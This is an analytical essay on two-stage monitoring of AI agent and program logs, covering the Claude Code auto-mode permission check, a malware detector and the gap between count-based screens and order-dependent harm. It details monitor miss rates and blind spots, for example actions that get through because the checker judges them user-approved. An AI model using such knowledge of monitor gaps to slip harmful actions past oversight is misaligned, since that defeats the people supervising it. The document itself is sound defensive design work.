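A company that can't read every log closely can use a monitor that takes little compute to choose which ones to read. *Learning Fast and Slow* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2017) presented an early example, a malware detector called PROPEDEUTICA. A random forest first estimated the probability that a program was malware from the frequencies of neighbouring pairs of system calls. The system treated programs below 30% as harmless and those above 70% as malware, and sent the rest to a neural network that processed longer sequences of calls.

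| Detector | Accuracy | False positive rate | Time per check on an ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest alone | 89.05% | 17.35% | 0.009 seconds |
| Random forest, then neural network | 94.34% | 8.75% | 0.088 seconds |
| Neural network alone | 94.84% | 7.76% | 1.41 seconds |

The combination was nearly as accurate as the neural network and about 16 times faster, even though 41.45% of cases went to the second stage. These results come from tests on recorded traces, half of them from malware. When the detectors ran live, the random forest's accuracy fell to 78% and the combination's to about 86%.

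PROPEDEUTICA's screen used pairs of calls, which preserve some order, so it wasn't purely count-based. The neural network differed from the forest in many other ways, so comparing the two doesn't measure how much order helps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a current example of a live monitor, the automatic permission check in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, pass without review, and so do edits inside the user's project. For most other actions, a language model quickly decides whether to allow or block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the first answer is to block, the model examines the same information again and reasons about it before deciding. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's own explanations, which might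 persuade it to make a wrong decision.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The closer check removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also released some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught. It can never recover an action that the quick check allowed. If t₁ is the share of dangerous actions the screen catches, and t₂ the share of those that the second stage also catches, the whole system catches

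$$t = t_1 \times t_2$$

Here t₁ is 93.4% and t is 83%, so t₂ is about 89%. The test had only 52 real dangerous actions, so this estimate is rough, and the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

The system counts its own refusals, although neither check counts actions. It stops the agent and asks a person after three refusals in a row or a total of twenty in one session. Only the first limit depends on order.

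Checks that need little compute can also guide a language model without deciding which runs it reviews. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at Huawei that marks possible signs of failure in each run and shortens the log to a fixed length. One language model then judges every run. If the checks miss a sign, the model's task is harder, but it still reviews the run. It can also miss anything that was removed when the log was shortened.

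### Harm that the screen doesn't pass on

A count-based screen saves work at the expense of harm that depends on order. Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs are harmful. Of these, 80 have unusual counts and 20 can be recognised only by the order of their actions. The screen flags 90% of the 80 and 5% of everything else:

- 72 of the 80 harmful runs with unusual counts
- 1 of the 20 harmful runs that depend on order
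- 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless runs

The second stage therefore receives 5,068 runs, of which 73 are harmful. Even if the second stage made no mistakes, the system would miss the 27 harmful runs that never reach it, and 19 of those depend on order. Making the second stage better at interpreting the order of actions wouldn't help catch those 19.

The screen reduces false alarms. Suppose the second stage is a language model that flags 90% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones. If it read all 100,000 runs, its precision would be 8.3%, as in the earlier example. If it read only the runs flagged by the screen, it would catch about 66 harmful runs instead of 90, but raise about 50 false alarms instead of 999, for a precision of 57%. This assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. In practice, the language model may be more likely to wrongly flag harmless runs that are unusual enough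 for the screen to flag.

People would be a poor choice for reviewing all 5,068 runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Since only one in 69 runs from the screen would be harmful, reviewers could easily fall into the same habit of approving everything.

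Rules about order can run in the first stage, alongside the count screen. A language model runs second because it is expensive, but a rule such as "no payment before an approval" needs very little memory and can check every log. Suppose a set of such rules flags 90% of the 20 order-dependent runs and 1% of all others, independently of the count screen. If the rules run after the screen, they can find at most the one order-dependent run that the screen flagged. If they run alongside it and the second stage receives every run that either flags, about 18 of the 20 order-dependent runs reach the second stage.

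The company could instead add a random 1% of the runs that the count screen didn't flag. The table compares the average results.

| What goes to the second stage | Harmful runs | Harmful runs that depend on order | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs flagged by counts | 73.0 | 1.0 | 4,995 |
| Runs flagged by counts or by order rules | 90.2 | 18.1 | 5,944 |
| Runs flagged by counts, and 1% of the rest | 73.3 | 1.2 | 5,944 |

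Order rules and random review each add 949 harmless runs. The order rules also add 17 harmful runs, while random review adds about one for every four batches of this size. With the same language model as the second stage, the system with order rules would catch about 81 harmful runs instead of 66, and its precision would stay close to 58%.

The order rules do this well only because someone knew which orders were harmful. Random review can find harm that nobody has written a rule for. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a screen for low-quality online content that uses random review this way. Items that score below the threshold pass automatically but can still be sampled for review.

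If the company processed one batch a week, a year of random review would include about 14 harmful runs that the count screen had missed, and about 10 of them would depend on order. If reviewers recognised all 14, the company could estimate that the screen had missed about 1,400 harmful runs that year, and could write order rules for the kinds the reviewers had found.
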